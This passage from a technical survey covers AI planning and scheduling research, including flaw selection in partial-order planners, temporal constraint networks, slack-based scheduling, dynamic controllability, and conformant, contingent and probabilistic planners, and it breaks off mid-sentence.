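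The remaining job has five walls, three to paint red and two green, and two rollers that cannot be cleaned once used. The painter can assign a roller to a wall only while the roller is clean, and so must assign one roller to all three red walls before filling it with red paint. Neither postponing throughout nor committing throughout solved the problem within 500 seconds. FLECS solved it in 4 seconds when it postponed choosing the order until it had considered all the red walls, then committed to painting them, and then did the same for the green ones.

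But in that experiment a person changed the setting at the right moments. The result shows that a good pattern of commitment exists for the problem, but not how a program would find it. Veloso and Stone suggest that a program could decide when to switch by analyzing the problem's structure or learning from experience. They also designed all three jobs to bring out these differences, so the results don't show how common each situation is.

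### Which decision to take next

POP's speed depends heavily on which flaw it repairs next. Researchers call the rule for choosing the next flaw a flaw selection strategy.

Joslin and Pollack proposed always choosing the flaw with the fewest possible repairs, a strategy they called least-cost flaw repair (LCFR). For an unmet condition, the number of repairs is the number of ways to supply it from the initial state, from actions already in the plan or from new actions. For a threat, it is the number of ways to remove it. Suppose one flaw has a single repair and another has five. Starting with the first flaw creates one partial plan and then five more, or six in total, while starting with the second creates five and then another five, or ten in total. If a flaw has no repair, the planner can discard the partial plan without working on its other flaws.

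In early experiments, LCFR searched far fewer partial plans than UCPOP's standard strategy, but it often took longer, partly because its implementation was inefficient and partly because it had to keep recounting the repairs for each flaw. A faster version counted them only once and treated the number as fixed.

Gerevini and Schubert limited this counting in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners*. Their strategy, ZLIFO, first handles threats that no later choice of object could remove. It then turns to the "zero commitment" cases, which are conditions with one supplier or none. If there are none of these, it works on the most recently added condition, which keeps the planner on one goal until that goal is finished. If two independent goals each involve ten dead ends, a planner that finishes one goal before starting the other meets about 20 dead ends, while a planner that switches between them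 may meet the same dead ends in up to 100 combinations.

Gerevini and Schubert also changed how UCPOP chooses which partial plan to work on. UCPOP had been adding up the steps, unmet conditions and threats in each plan and preferring plans with a low total. They left out the threats, because a single new constraint can make a large number of them disappear. Both changes helped with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs:

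| Next flaw | Count used to rank partial plans | Partial plans created | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Most recent | Steps, conditions and threats | 160,911 | 204.5 s |
| Most recent | Steps and conditions | 751 | 0.97 s |
| ZLIFO | Steps, conditions and threats | 1,816 | 6.90 s |
| ZLIFO | Steps and conditions | 253 | 0.54 s |

Here the new ranking accounts for most of the improvement. On other problems, including one about repairing a refrigerator, the ranking made no difference and ZLIFO accounted for all of the improvement. Together, the two changes made planning between five and more than a thousand times faster on problems that had been hard for UCPOP, but hardly affected easy ones. On the Sussman anomaly, UCPOP created 44 partial plans before the changes and 41 after, but took slightly longer with the changes.

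Gerevini and Schubert found that ZLIFO searched fewer partial plans than LCFR on hard problems. This was puzzling if what mattered was choosing the flaw with the fewest repairs, as LCFR does. Pollack, Joslin and Paolucci tried to explain the difference in *Flaw Selection Strategies For Partial-Order Planning* (1997) by comparing ten strategies on 43 problems. They measured how many more partial plans each strategy created than the best strategy for the same problem. On the 33 problems in their basic set, ZLIFO created an average of 213% more and LCFR 648% more.

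Pollack and colleagues found that ZLIFO's advantage came mostly from how it handles threats that depend on the value of a variable. ZLIFO leaves these threats until the end, when many have disappeared, while LCFR may spend time repairing them earlier. When they modified LCFR to postpone these threats too, it had the lowest average of all ten strategies on the basic problems, and on the whole the smaller search made up for the time it spent counting repairs.

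A simple strategy that selects any flaw with at most one repair, and otherwise the most recent flaw, did almost as well as LCFR on the basic problems. Most of LCFR's benefit may therefore come from making forced decisions early, and it remained unclear whether comparing the number of repairs for other flaws helps at all.

Postponing threats made the search worse on Tileworld, a set of problems in which an agent must go to a tile, pick it up and then go to a hole to fill it. If the planner repairs the threats between these two trips early, it establishes their order. Planners that left the threats for later could waste a long time on plans in which the agent goes to the hole first. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reversed the order in which the planner listed each action's preconditions, because the planner then happened to find the right order of trips another way. A strategy's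 apparent advantage can therefore depend on how someone happened to write down the problem.

In another example, a briefcase starts at home with a paycheck inside. The plan must get the paycheck to the bank and a dictionary to the office, and the briefcase must end up at home. Both items can travel only in the briefcase. The combined strategy starts with the trips to the bank and the office, because there is only one way to make each delivery. It then turns to getting the briefcase home, which seems to have few options. But the deliveries aren't fully planned yet, so the planner has to guess where the briefcase will be coming from. ZLIFO finishes planning the deliveries first, after which bringing the briefcase home is easy. A decision with few options can still be premature, because the right option may depend on another decision that is still open.

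Joslin and Pollack also asked whether early commitment is ever a good idea. Their planner, Descartes, could postpone every kind of decision, including the choice of supplier, by turning the planning problem into a set of constraints. They found in experiments that postponing more decisions than ordinary planners do can be worthwhile, but that postponing all of them can be inefficient.

*Commitment Strategies in Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Tsuneto et al., 1996) compared strategies for planners that break broad tasks into smaller ones. One strategy left the choice of objects open as long as possible, and another settled it before breaking a task down. Each did well in some domains. A third strategy, which made whichever decision created fewer branches, did well in a broader range of domains.

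### How planners that search through states took over

By the end of the 1990s, the fastest planners no longer used partial-order search. Graphplan fixed each action at a time step, which is a stronger commitment than most total-order planners make. These fixed times let it record which actions were incompatible and use that to reduce the search.

Other planners, such as HSP and FF, returned to the oldest method, which searches forward from the initial state one action at a time. They made it practical by estimating how far each state is from the goal, using an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a true fact false.

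In the door example, suppose the person has the keys and has unlocked the door. The estimate is then one step, leaving. Taking that step lowers the estimate to zero. Dropping the keys raises it to two, because the person would have to get the keys again and then leave. A planner that compares these estimates tries leaving first and avoids the simple search's mistake. It can calculate them because, unlike a planner with unordered actions, it knows the complete state after every action.

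RePOP (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2001) brought similar estimates to partial-order planning. A partial-order planner has no current state to measure from, so RePOP estimates how hard it would be to achieve a partial plan's unmet conditions from the initial state. It also rejects partial plans that require incompatible facts to be true together. When an action can go before or after a causal link, RePOP can record that one of the two orderings must hold without choosing between them. It was much faster than UCPOP, and it beat Graphplan in several domains where many actions can happen in parallel.

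VHPOP, by Younes and Simmons, combined distance estimates with the research on flaw selection. It could try several flaw selection strategies on the same problem and handle actions that take time. At the 2002 International Planning Competition, it was competitive with established planners of other kinds.

RePOP and VHPOP show that leaving the order of actions open was not the main reason the older partial-order planners were slow. Those planners lacked good estimates of which partial plans were worth pursuing. But planners that search through states could make such estimates more simply, and most later work on classical planning followed them. Partial orders remained common in hierarchical planning, where a broad task often breaks into smaller ones with no fixed order. The 2023 International Planning Competition had separate hierarchical tracks for totally ordered and partially ordered problems.

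### Removing unnecessary orderings afterwards

Another advantage of partial-order plans is that whoever carries them out can choose between several orders. Minton and colleagues considered this a weak reason for using a partial-order planner, because a program can find a sequence first and then remove the unnecessary orderings, a process called plan deordering.

For example, given the sequence "buy ticket, buy guidebook, fly", a deordering program keeps both purchases before the flight and removes the ordering between them. This produces the same partial-order plan that POP would find.

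How hard it is to find a least constrained plan depends on how one defines "least constrained." Bäckström showed that a program can efficiently produce a plan that would no longer be guaranteed to work if any ordering were removed. Finding a plan with the fewest orderings for a given set of actions is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

The two can differ because the original sequence may have put some actions in an awkward order. Suppose someone wants to mop the kitchen floor, turn on the heating and carry in the groceries. The floor is dry at first, mopping wets it, the heating dries it, and the person can carry in groceries only across a dry floor. The sequence "mop, heat, carry" works, but a program can't remove any of its orderings. But if the person carries in the groceries before mopping, they can turn on the heating at any time. That plan needs only one ordering,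 but to reach it the program has to reverse an ordering rather than just delete some, which is called reordering.

Muise, Beck and McIlraith (2016) used a general-purpose logic solver to find plans with the fewest orderings between actions, both when orderings could only be deleted and when they could also be reversed. The solver had to obey strict rules, such as that every condition must have a supplier and no action may undo the condition before it is used. Within those rules, it left as many pairs of actions unordered as it could. An older, faster method was good at finding the fewest orderings achievable by deletion alone. The solver produced more flexible plans when it could also reverse orderings.

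A planner can therefore commit to an order while it searches and still return a plan that leaves the order open. But deordering can't reopen every choice the planner made. If the planner chose apple for the pie filling, deordering may let the cook make the filling before the dough, but the filling will still be apple.

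## Leaving times and resources open in a schedule

A partial-order plan specifies which actions must come before others, but not when they start or how long they take. In a factory or a kitchen, jobs take time and have deadlines, and two of them may need the same machine. A scheduler that follows least commitment leaves start times open and orders two jobs only if they could conflict.

### Events and the time between them

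Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, represent the timing of a problem as a network of events, such as the start or the end of a job. In a simple temporal network, each constraint gives a single range for the time between two events *X* and *Y*:

*a* ≤ *Y* − *X* ≤ *b*

One special event marks time 0, so a deadline is also a limit on the time between two events.

Suppose job A takes 3 hours, job B takes 2, and both need the same machine, which is available until hour 8. Together they take 5 hours, so either can go first. Now suppose a customer needs A by hour 4. If B goes first, A can't finish before hour 5, so A must go first. The deadline settles the order but leaves the start times open. A can start at any time between hours 0 and 1, and B at any time between hours 3 and 6.

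A program can find these ranges by adding up limits. B must end by hour 8 and takes 2 hours, so it must start by hour 6. A can't start before hour 0, takes 3 hours and must end before B starts, so B can't start before hour 3. Larger networks usually have many chains of limits between two events, and the tightest chain sets the limit between them. Dechter and colleagues treat each limit as an arrow with a length, which may be negative, so that the tightest chain is the shortest path between the events. Standard shortest-path algorithms find all of these paths in polynomial time.

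The same method detects contradictions. If B goes first, the network contains these five limits:

- end of A − time 0 ≤ 4
- start of A − end of A ≤ −3
- end of B − start of A ≤ 0
- start of B − end of B ≤ −2
- time 0 − start of B ≤ 0

Every event appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left sides add up to 0. The right sides add up to −1, which would make 0 less than or equal to −1. In the graph, these limits form a loop of negative length, and a simple temporal network has a solution exactly when it contains no such loop. The total of −1 also means the schedule is one hour short. *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems* (2026) concerns the related problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible when they can't all hold.

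The ranges for A and B depend on each other. If A starts at hour 1, B can no longer start at hour 3. But Dechter and colleagues proved that a program can assign times to the events in any order, choosing any time that the shortest-path limits still allow, and never reach a dead end. A scheduler can therefore postpone the choice of start times without having to backtrack over them.

This guarantee doesn't cover the choice between A first and B first, because "A before B or B before A" is not a single range. Dechter and colleagues give a similar example in which John goes to work by car or bus, and Fred by car or carpool. The four combinations each need their own simple network. Every further either/or choice doubles the number of networks, so most of the work in scheduling goes into choosing orders.

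### Choosing an order by its slack

Many schedulers of the early 1990s searched for a start time for each job, but Smith and Cheng (1993) searched only for orderings between pairs of jobs that need the same machine. Their program adds one ordering, updates the earliest and latest times of all the jobs, and repeats until no two jobs can overlap on a machine. This method, called precedence constraint posting, usually produces a schedule that allows many different start times.

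To decide which ordering to add, the program calculates how much spare time each one would leave. This spare time is the slack. For jobs *i* and *j*,

slack(*i* before *j*) = latest finish of *j* − earliest start of *i* − (duration of *i* + duration of *j*)

In the example with a deadline of hour 4 for A, putting A first leaves 8 − 0 − 5 = 3 hours of slack. Putting B first leaves 4 − 0 − 5 = −1, which makes that order impossible. If only one order has negative slack, the program must use the other. If both do, the problem has no solution under the orderings chosen so far.

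With a deadline of hour 6 for A, the slacks would be 3 and 1, so both orders would still be possible and the program would need a rule for guessing. Smith and Cheng's rule puts A first because that keeps more slack for later decisions. When several pairs are undecided, the program starts with the pair that has the smallest slack in either order, since a tight decision is the most likely to become impossible if the program postpones it. This resembles the flaw selection strategies that start with the flaw that has the fewest repairs.

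Smith and Cheng tested the method on 60 random problems, each with ten jobs of five steps and five machines. Their program never backtracked and simply stopped if it reached a contradiction, but it still solved 56 of the problems, in an average of 0.2 seconds. Two more elaborate schedulers, which forecast the demand for each machine over time, solved all 60 but took 78 and 128 seconds on average. Part of that gap arises because Smith and Cheng wrote their program in C, while the other two were in Lisp. Three simple priority rules of a common kind solved between 42 and 47 problems.

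Looking only at the smallest slack can be misleading. If one pair of jobs has slacks of 20 and 3 and another has 5 and 5, the basic rule starts with the first pair because 3 is the smallest slack, even though one of that pair's orders leaves plenty of room. Smith and Cheng divided each slack by √*S*, where *S* is the pair's smaller slack divided by its larger one. The first pair's lowest score becomes 3/√0.15, or about 7.7, while the second pair's stays at 5, so the second pair goes first. This version solved 58 of the 60 problems, and a variant combining two different roots solved all 60. Smith and Cheng compared several settings on these same problems, so the perfect score may partly reflect tuning.

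### Partial-order schedules and their flexibility

Some resources can serve several jobs at once, up to a limit. A four-burner stove can't hold three dishes at the same time if they need one, two and three burners. The cook has to make the two-burner and three-burner dishes one after the other. Separating the two smaller dishes wouldn't help, because they fit on the stove together. A scheduler for such resources looks for sets of jobs that together exceed the capacity but would fit if any one job were removed, and makes one job in each set wait until another has finished.

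A partial-order schedule has enough ordering constraints between jobs that any start times consistent with them also respect the resource limits. Policella, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Generating Robust Schedules through Temporal Flexibility*, studied how to build such schedules so that they can absorb delays. In the machine example, the two ranges of start times need the ordering "A before B" to form a partial-order schedule, because the ranges alone would let both jobs start at hour 0.

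Policella and colleagues measured flexibility in several ways. The simplest is to count the pairs of jobs that have no order between them. Another measure, fluidity, looks at how much the gap between two jobs can vary:

fluidity = 100 × Σ (longest gap − shortest gap) / (*H* · *n* · (*n* − 1))

The gap runs from the end of one job to the start of another, and it is negative if the other job starts before the first one ends. The sum covers every pair in both directions, *n* is the number of jobs, and *H* is an upper bound on the length of the schedule.

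In the machine example, before the scheduler chooses an order, B can start from 4 hours before A ends to 3 hours after, a range of 7 hours. A's start has the same range relative to B's end. With *H* = 8, fluidity is 100 × 14/16 = 87.5. Putting A before B shrinks each range to 3 hours and lowers fluidity to 37.5, a loss of 57%. The number of unordered pairs falls from one to zero, a loss of 100%. Fluidity falls by less because B can still move by several hours, though never ahead of A.

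One measure of stability divides each job's slack by the number of jobs that would have to move if that job used all of its slack. A job that can run late without disturbing many others gets a high score.

### Keeping every option open, or fixing times first

Policella and colleagues compared two ways to build a partial-order schedule. Their envelope method follows least commitment throughout. For each moment, it calculates the highest demand for a resource that any remaining choice of start times could produce. If that demand exceeds the capacity, the method adds an ordering, and it repeats this until no choice of start times can cause a conflict.

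Their other method first finds one schedule with fixed times. It starts every job as early as possible and adds orderings only for the conflicts that occur in that schedule. Once the schedule works, the method discards those orderings and restores flexibility in a step called chaining. Chaining treats a resource with a capacity of four as four separate units, assigns each job to particular units, and orders only the jobs that follow each other on the same unit. Like plan deordering, it starts from a finished solution and removes some of the unnecessary constraints.

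The benchmark had three sets of 270 project scheduling problems, with 10, 20 or 30 jobs and five resources. Some pairs of jobs also had a minimum or maximum time between their starts. Policella and colleagues ran each method with three ways of looking for conflicts, from a simple check of pairs to a more thorough search for sets of jobs that exceed the capacity. These are results for the problems with 30 jobs:

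| | Envelope, simple check | Envelope, thorough check | Fixed times first, thorough check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problems solved | 43% | 82% | 97% |
| Average time | 24.8 s | 68.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Average schedule length | 118 | 116 | 79 |
| Orderings added | 63 | 60 | 34 |
| Unordered pairs lost | 77% | 84% | 75% |
| Fluidity lost | 31% | 44% | 40% |
| Stability lost | 42% | 44% | 28% |

Fixing times first was faster and solved more problems. Its schedules were about a third shorter and more flexible by most of the measures. The envelope method with the simple check kept more fluidity on these problems. But it solved only 117 of the 270, and every row after the first covers only problems that all six versions solved, so the comparison of flexibility leaves out more than half of the largest problems.

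Policella and colleagues attribute the result to the number of orderings. The envelope method has to rule out every conflict that could happen under any choice of times, and it does so one conflict at a time, so it may add an ordering when a different one would have removed several conflicts at once.

For example, a cook has two ovens, a roast that takes 2 hours, and bread, a cake and a pie that take 1 hour each. At most two dishes can be in the ovens at once. A scheduler that removes possible conflicts one by one might put the roast before the bread, then the roast before the cake, then the bread before the pie. This prevents every conflict, but the meal takes 4 hours and only two pairs of dishes remain unordered.

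Now suppose the cook starts from a fixed schedule, with the roast and then the pie in one oven, and the bread and then the cake in the other. Chaining keeps only two orderings, roast before pie and bread before cake, and leaves the other four pairs of dishes unordered. The meal takes 3 hours. If the bread needs another half hour, the cake has to wait, but the roast and the pie are unaffected.

The envelope method thus postponed more decisions during its search but often left fewer open in the finished schedule. *Solve-and-robustify* (Policella, Cesta and colleagues, 2009) later extended the approach of fixing times first by starting from several initial schedules. These versions performed better still, and their advantage grew with problem size.

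### Choosing times as events occur

A dispatcher is a program that carries out a flexible schedule. It keeps a range of permitted times for each event and picks the actual time only as the schedule runs.

In the machine example, A may start between hours 0 and 1. If an operator arrives half an hour late, the dispatcher can start A at hour 0.5. A then ends at 3.5, so the range for B shrinks from 3–6 to 3.5–6. If A hasn't started by hour 1, the dispatcher has to start it immediately, because waiting longer would miss the deadline.

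Hunsberger (2013), in *Dynamic Controllability of STNUs*, describes how to make such updates fast. After each event, the dispatcher can update all the ranges in time proportional to the number of events. Updates are even faster if a program adds the necessary limits to the network beforehand, because the dispatcher then only has to update the events directly connected to the one that just happened. This preparation takes longer, but it happens before anyone is waiting for a decision.

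All of this assumes that the dispatcher controls every event. In practice, a dispatcher can decide when to start a chemical reaction but usually not how long it takes. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, pointed out that the ordinary test of whether a network is workable does not distinguish events the dispatcher controls from events it does not.

Suppose that A takes between 2 and 4 hours, and nobody knows how long until it ends. B takes 2 hours, must come after A, and must end by hour 5. The shortest-path calculation finds no contradiction and lowers A's maximum duration to 3 hours, which would leave enough time for B. But the dispatcher can't make A finish early, and if A takes 4 hours, B will be late. When the dispatcher can't control some durations, a network needs to be controllable, meaning that the dispatcher can meet the constraints whatever those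 durations turn out to be. Researchers distinguish three kinds of controllability, according to what the dispatcher knows when it chooses its times.

A network is *strongly controllable* if one fixed set of start times works for all possible durations. If A starts at hour 0 and B may end as late as hour 8, the dispatcher can schedule B for hour 4. A will always have finished by then, so the dispatcher doesn't need to observe anything.

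A network is *weakly controllable* if, for every combination of durations, a dispatcher who knew the durations in advance could find suitable start times. Suppose a worker must begin heating a mould exactly one hour before A ends. The worker should begin at hour 1 if A takes 2 hours and at hour 3 if it takes 4. But at hour 1 the worker can't tell how long A will take, and so doesn't know whether to begin.

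A network is *dynamically controllable* if the dispatcher can always choose suitable times using only what it has already observed. Suppose the worker must begin heating between an hour before A ends and half an hour after. No fixed time works, because a 2-hour A requires heating to begin by hour 2.5, and a 4-hour A requires it to begin no earlier than hour 3. But the worker can begin when A ends or at hour 3, whichever comes first. If A is still running at hour 3, it will end within an hour, so it is safe to begin.

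Strong controllability implies dynamic controllability, which implies weak controllability. Dynamic controllability is the most useful in practice because it matches what a dispatcher knows. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed that testing for it is tractable, although it had looked like the hardest of the three to test because a program has to consider strategies rather than single schedules. They also showed how to efficiently execute a network that passes the test. Some later algorithms add waiting rules like the one for the mould to the network while testing it, and the dispatcher then follows them.

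Flexibility can also slow decisions during execution. *Execution of Temporal Plans with Uncertainty* (Morris and Muscettola, 2000) presented two ways to execute such networks. One keeps all the available flexibility but may need updates that take a lot of computation. The other gives up some flexibility to make decisions about as fast as in an ordinary network.

Unlike POP, a dispatcher waits for information that isn't in the problem description, like the robot waiting to hear which pie its owner wants. But the dispatcher is already given the criteria for a good schedule and the latest time the information can arrive.

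### Recent results

Researchers still set fixed times first, then use chaining and dynamic controllability. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (Van den Houten, Planken and colleagues, 2024) applies this combination to problems like those in biomanufacturing, where a cooling step may have to start between 10 and 30 minutes after fermentation starts. A delay elsewhere can keep the cooling equipment busy past that window and ruin the batch.

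Their method finds a schedule with fixed times, chains the jobs, checks whether the network is dynamically controllable, and lets a dispatcher start each job as early as the network allows. They compared it with a proactive scheduler, which fixes all start times in advance to suit a range of durations, and a reactive scheduler, which re-solves the remaining problem whenever a job ends at an unexpected time.

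The tests used 250 problems, each with 10 to 100 jobs and ten random sets of durations. A job with a normal duration of 9 could take between 6 and 12 at the lower of two noise levels, and between 3 and 15 at the higher.

The dispatcher produced the shortest schedules overall. On problems with 50 jobs and low noise, its schedules were about 3% shorter than those of either alternative, counting only cases that both compared methods completed. It also needed much less computation during execution than repeated rescheduling.

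How the method compared with the alternatives depended on the noise. With 50 jobs and low noise, it met all the constraints in 77% of cases, compared with 86% for the alternatives. Checking every possible duration beforehand was a handicap here, because the method counts as having failed whenever the network isn't dynamically controllable, even if the durations that actually occur would have caused no trouble. With 100 jobs and high noise, the same check was a large advantage, and the method succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 33% to 36% for the alternatives.

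Many more networks passed the test when van den Houten and colleagues built the initial schedule using the longest possible duration for each job, so a flexible schedule can depend on a cautious choice at the start.

*Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (Hedea, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies a similar method to factories in which a task can run on any of several machines. A constraint solver chooses the machines and the order of tasks, and a dispatcher then chooses the times. Hedea asked how much slack a deadline needs before the network becomes dynamically controllable. He proposed adding up the differences between the longest and shortest durations of each job's tasks, then allowing every job its shortest possible running time plus the largest of these totals.

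On the test problems, the networks became controllable at close to the predicted amount. A job can't be guaranteed to meet its deadline if it has less time than its tasks may take, but the time given by the formula isn't always enough, because it leaves out time spent waiting for a machine. Two jobs that each take 2 to 4 hours on the same machine could need 8 hours in total, but the formula would give both a deadline of hour 4. Such queues are easier to avoid in the four test problems, which had between five and ten machines and often several options for each task.

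Both methods leave the times open but fix the machines and the order of the jobs before execution starts. If job A is running late on a machine and job B is ready to go on it next, the dispatcher can only delay B. Van den Houten and colleagues suggest letting the dispatcher reorder jobs during execution as future work.

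## Plans that act first and branch when a fact is learned

The dispatchers in the last section react to what they observe only by choosing when to start jobs already in the schedule, even if the schedule is dynamically controllable. Sometimes the missing information determines which actions to take. A driver may need another route if a road turns out to be blocked, and a robot may need different fruit depending on which pie its owner turns out to want.

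In the 1990s, researchers extended partial-order planners and Graphplan to problems in which some facts about the initial state are unknown or an action can have several outcomes. Such a planner can look for a conformant plan, which works whatever the unknown facts are and needs no observation, or a contingent plan, which includes observations during execution and branches on their results.

### Plans that work without finding out

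Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, explain why a planner might do without observation. For example, it may be hard to test whether a surgical instrument is sterile, but sterilizing it is easy and makes the test unnecessary. They also mention a patient who has one of several diseases that doctors can't tell apart. A conformant plan for the patient is a set of drugs that treats every disease without harmful interactions.

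The planner CGP takes a goal, a set of actions and a description of the possible initial states. It returns a plan without branches that reaches the goal from every one of those states. The standard test is a puzzle called the bomb in the toilet. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. The agent can't tell which package it is, so the plan is to dunk both.

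CGP treats each possible initial state as a separate world and builds a Graphplan-style graph for each. Dunking package 1 solves the problem in one world, and dunking package 2 solves it in the other. But an agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't perform an action in only one of them, so CGP has to check what each action would do in all the others. Suppose that dunking a package also clogs the toilet. If the bomb is in package 2, dunking package 1 first leaves the bomb armed and prevents the agent from dunking package 2. The agent can solve this by dunking one package, flushing, and dunking the other, but if it can't flush, there is no conformant plan.

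With one toilet and five packages, CGP found a plan in 0.21 seconds, while an earlier planner called UDTPOP needed 149 seconds. The method is limited by the number of possible worlds, since *k* independent unknown facts produce 2^*k* worlds. On the problem with four packages, adding two unknown facts unrelated to the bomb raised the time from 0.057 to 9.1 seconds. With three such facts, CGP found no plan within five minutes. CGP also ignores probabilities, so it plans as carefully for an unlikely possibility as for a likely one.

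### A branch for each observation

CNLP, which Peot and Smith presented in 1992, extends SNLP to contingent plans. Its input includes observation actions with several possible outcomes, such as finding a road clear or blocked. When part of the plan relies on one outcome, CNLP also has to plan for the others. Labels on the steps of the finished plan show which steps the agent needs after which observations.

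Steps from different branches can threaten each other's causal links. CNLP can remove such a threat by reordering the steps, as POP does, or by conditioning, a new method that restricts the two steps to incompatible outcomes so that no execution includes both.

CNLP has trouble when a possible outcome leaves no way to reach the goal. In Peot and Smith's example, someone wants to drive to a ski resort, but snow may have blocked the only road. A planner that requires every branch to succeed can't return even the obvious plan of driving there if the road is clear. Peot and Smith suggested allowing the planner to abandon the goal in some branches. Pryor and Collins point out in *Planning for Contingencies* that the planner would then need a heavy penalty for abandoning the goal, or it would do so even when a solution exists.

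Pryor and Collins's planner, Cassandra, adds explicit decision steps to its plans. In one of their examples, a driver wants to reach Evanston by Western Avenue, or by Ashland if Western is blocked. Cassandra adds a step for deciding between the routes, whose precondition is knowing whether Western is blocked. It puts this precondition on the agenda like any other and satisfies it by adding a step to check the traffic, which requires driving to the junction with Western. From there, the driver either turns onto Western or continues to Ashland.

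Both branches include the drive to the junction. Pryor and Collins describe planning as making decisions in advance, and contingent plans as a way to defer decisions when information is missing. This extends least commitment from constructing a plan to executing it. POP must settle every choice of action before it returns a plan, whereas Cassandra can return a plan that leaves a choice open and includes the steps for getting the information needed to make it.

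Cassandra labels the steps that the agent must take in a given branch differently from those it must not take there, and leaves other steps unlabelled. Suppose the goal is to have a coin heads up and the plan begins by tossing it. If it lands tails up, the agent must turn it over. If it lands heads up, the plan has to forbid turning it over, because that would ruin the result. In the bomb puzzle, by contrast, carrying package 1 to the toilet does no harm if the bomb is in package 2, so the plan need not forbid it.

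The basic version of Cassandra can't solve the bomb puzzle without something like an X-ray machine, because it always plans to find out which branch to follow. Pryor and Collins extended it so that it can decide to execute all the branches, which works if they don't interfere with each other.

Cassandra needs a complete list of possible outcomes and plans separately for each. If someone has to open a safe to get money for an evening out, Cassandra needs one branch for every possible combination. Each branch then repeats the same trip to a restaurant and the cinema, because the planner can't merge branches once the safe is open. Pryor and Collins considered their implementation too slow for practical use. *Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld, Anderson and Smith, 1998) presented a faster contingent planner, based on Graphplan, that also finds some plans CNLP and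 Cassandra miss.

### Accepting a chance of failure

CGP and Cassandra look for plans that are certain to work. The planner Buridan takes a probability for each possible initial state and each outcome of an action, along with a threshold from the user. It stops when it finds a plan whose probability of success is at least the threshold.

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate this with a robot that has to pick up a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95% of the time and a wet one 50%, so picking up the block immediately works with probability

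0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

If the user requires a success probability of 0.9, Buridan has to improve the plan. The robot can first try to dry its gripper, which works 80% of the time. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.923. The shorter plan would have been enough for a threshold of 0.8.

Buridan's plans contain no branches. C-Buridan adds observations that may be wrong, and steps that depend on them. Draper, Hanks and Weld's *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* describes a robot that must paint a part, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify a supervisor. The part is flawed with probability 0.3. The robot can't see flaws, but at the start every flawed part also has a blemish. An inspection reports a blemish 90% of the time when there is one, and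 never when there isn't.

Without inspecting, the robot's best option is to assume that the part is sound, which is right 70% of the time. C-Buridan's plan is to inspect the part, paint it, ship or reject it depending on the report, and notify the supervisor in either case. The report leads to the wrong choice only if the part is flawed and the inspection misses the blemish, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Painting also fails 5% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215. Unlike Cassandra's branches, these rejoin, so the plan contains only one step for notifying the supervisor.

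A step that every branch needs can still be a bad first step. The robot has to paint the part whatever the inspection shows, but it must inspect first because paint covers the blemish, which is the only clue to the flaw. C-Buridan gets this order by resolving an ordinary threat. The inspection depends on the blemish's initial condition, and painting could change that condition, so the planner puts painting after the inspection.

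C-Buridan also takes a threshold, and it searches for any plan that meets it rather than the best plan. Inspecting the part a second time would further improve the odds of success, but the plan doesn't need that step once it reaches the threshold.

### Planning early or planning late

A contingent planner works out every branch before the agent acts. An agent can instead plan up to an observation, carry out that part, and plan the rest once it knows the result. This way it never plans for results that don't occur, but it acts before it has a complete plan.

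In *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini tested how far such an agent should plan before it starts to act. A simulated robot had to close three toolboxes and bolt each one shut with a particular bolt. It knew where all the wrenches were, but it had to use a sensor to learn any unknown bolt size before it could tell which wrench it needed. It could bolt a box shut and later discover that the wrench for another bolt was inside. A run counted as successful only if the robot never had to undo anything.

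The planner BUMP could use either of two strategies that Olawsky and Gini defined in 1990. With Stop and Execute, it plans until it reaches a goal that depends on a sensor reading. The robot then carries out the steps up to that reading, and planning resumes. With Continue Elsewhere, BUMP sets such a goal aside and plans everything else as far as it can before the robot moves.

Continue Elsewhere did better than Stop and Execute when one bolt size was unknown, because BUMP had more of the plan to work with and could reorder conflicting steps in time. With two unknown sizes, it usually did worse. With three, it succeeded on 22% of the problems, compared with 37% for Stop and Execute. As the number of unknown sizes grew, BUMP's advance decisions about the order of steps became more arbitrary, and the robot then acted on them.

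The order in which BUMP took up its goals also mattered. When one size was unknown, Stop and Execute succeeded every time if BUMP started with the box whose bolt was unknown, and 63% of the time otherwise. Krebsbach and colleagues concluded that the robot should do most of its sensing as early as possible.

They also considered guessing a size instead of sensing it. When all three sizes are unknown, sensing them all succeeds at most 37% of the time. When only two are unknown, the best rate is 67%. Guessing one size with 55% accuracy therefore works about as well as using a perfect sensor, since 0.55 × 0.67 ≈ 0.37. Even a perfect sensor may not help, because its answer may come after the robot has closed the wrong box.

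XII, a planner for software agents, also mixes planning with execution. It can't plan every step of printing all the files in a directory in advance because it has no list of the files. It runs the command that lists the directory and then plans to print each file it finds. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) is mainly about avoiding unnecessary observations. XII records the topics on which its information is complete, so that it doesn't look for information it already has. On 22 file-handling problems, the agent executed 55 steps with this record. Without it, the agent executed 724, even though it ran out of time on eight of the problems.

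Acting before planning is finished is dangerous when an action can't be undone. Golden and colleagues use the story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a prisoner must open one of two doors and can learn what is behind a door only by opening it. Opening the right door is a winning plan, but no planner can guarantee finding it. Similarly, because deleting a file may make a solvable problem unsolvable, Golden and colleagues could not say whether XII is complete in the usual sense of finding a plan whenever one exists.

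### A preference as a hidden fact

The unknowns in these examples are all facts about the world, such as where a bomb is. A planner can handle an unknown preference in the same way if someone describes the preference as a fact. For the pie, the description needs four additions:

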